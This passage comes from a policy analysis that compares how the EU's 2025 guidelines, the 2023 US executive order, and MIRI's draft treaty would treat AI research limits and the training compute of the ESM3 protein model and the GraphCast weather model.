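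The draft also covers research, which neither the EU's guidelines nor the American order tried to restrict. It permits and encourages work on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials and climate modelling, as long as the work doesn't advance general abilities. It restricts work on better training methods for general models and on the design of more efficient AI chips. AlphaChip would face those restrictions even though it can only lay out chips. A new optimiser as widely useful as Muon would face them too, whichever field it came from.

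Scher and colleagues justify the research limits with an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress. But their own rule would probably have allowed the transformer as work on translation. Anyone writing a rule about research has to guess in advance which ideas will carry over to general models, and past guesses of this kind have been poor.

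### ESM3 and GraphCast under the three rules

ESM3 took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train and GraphCast at most about 9 × 10^21, by the estimates used earlier.

| Rule | ESM3 (proteins) | GraphCast (weather) |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2025 | Outside: 11 times the compute threshold, but no language | Outside: too little compute and no language |
| US order, 2023 to 2025 | Developer must report: 11 times the biological threshold | No report: 11,000 times below the general threshold |
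| MIRI's draft treaty | Illegal without an exception: 10% over the limit | Free: 10% under the first threshold |

GraphCast gets the same result under all three rules. Its training compute was probably much lower than estimated, so its margin under the treaty is probably wider than 10%. The treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s to be in a monitored facility. GraphCast's 32 chips had a little over half that power and about 80% of the memory that the treaty allows, so DeepMind could have trained it without declaring anything.

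The three sets of rules treat ESM3 differently. The EU Act's general-purpose rules don't cover it because they apply to models with a broad range of abilities. The American order singled it out because of its subject, and the treaty would ban it because of how much computing was used to train it. A developer could get under the treaty's limit by training for 10% less time, which would hardly change what the model can do. Evo 2, at about twice the limit, would need an exception, and it is unclear whether a model of DNA counts as medical technology.
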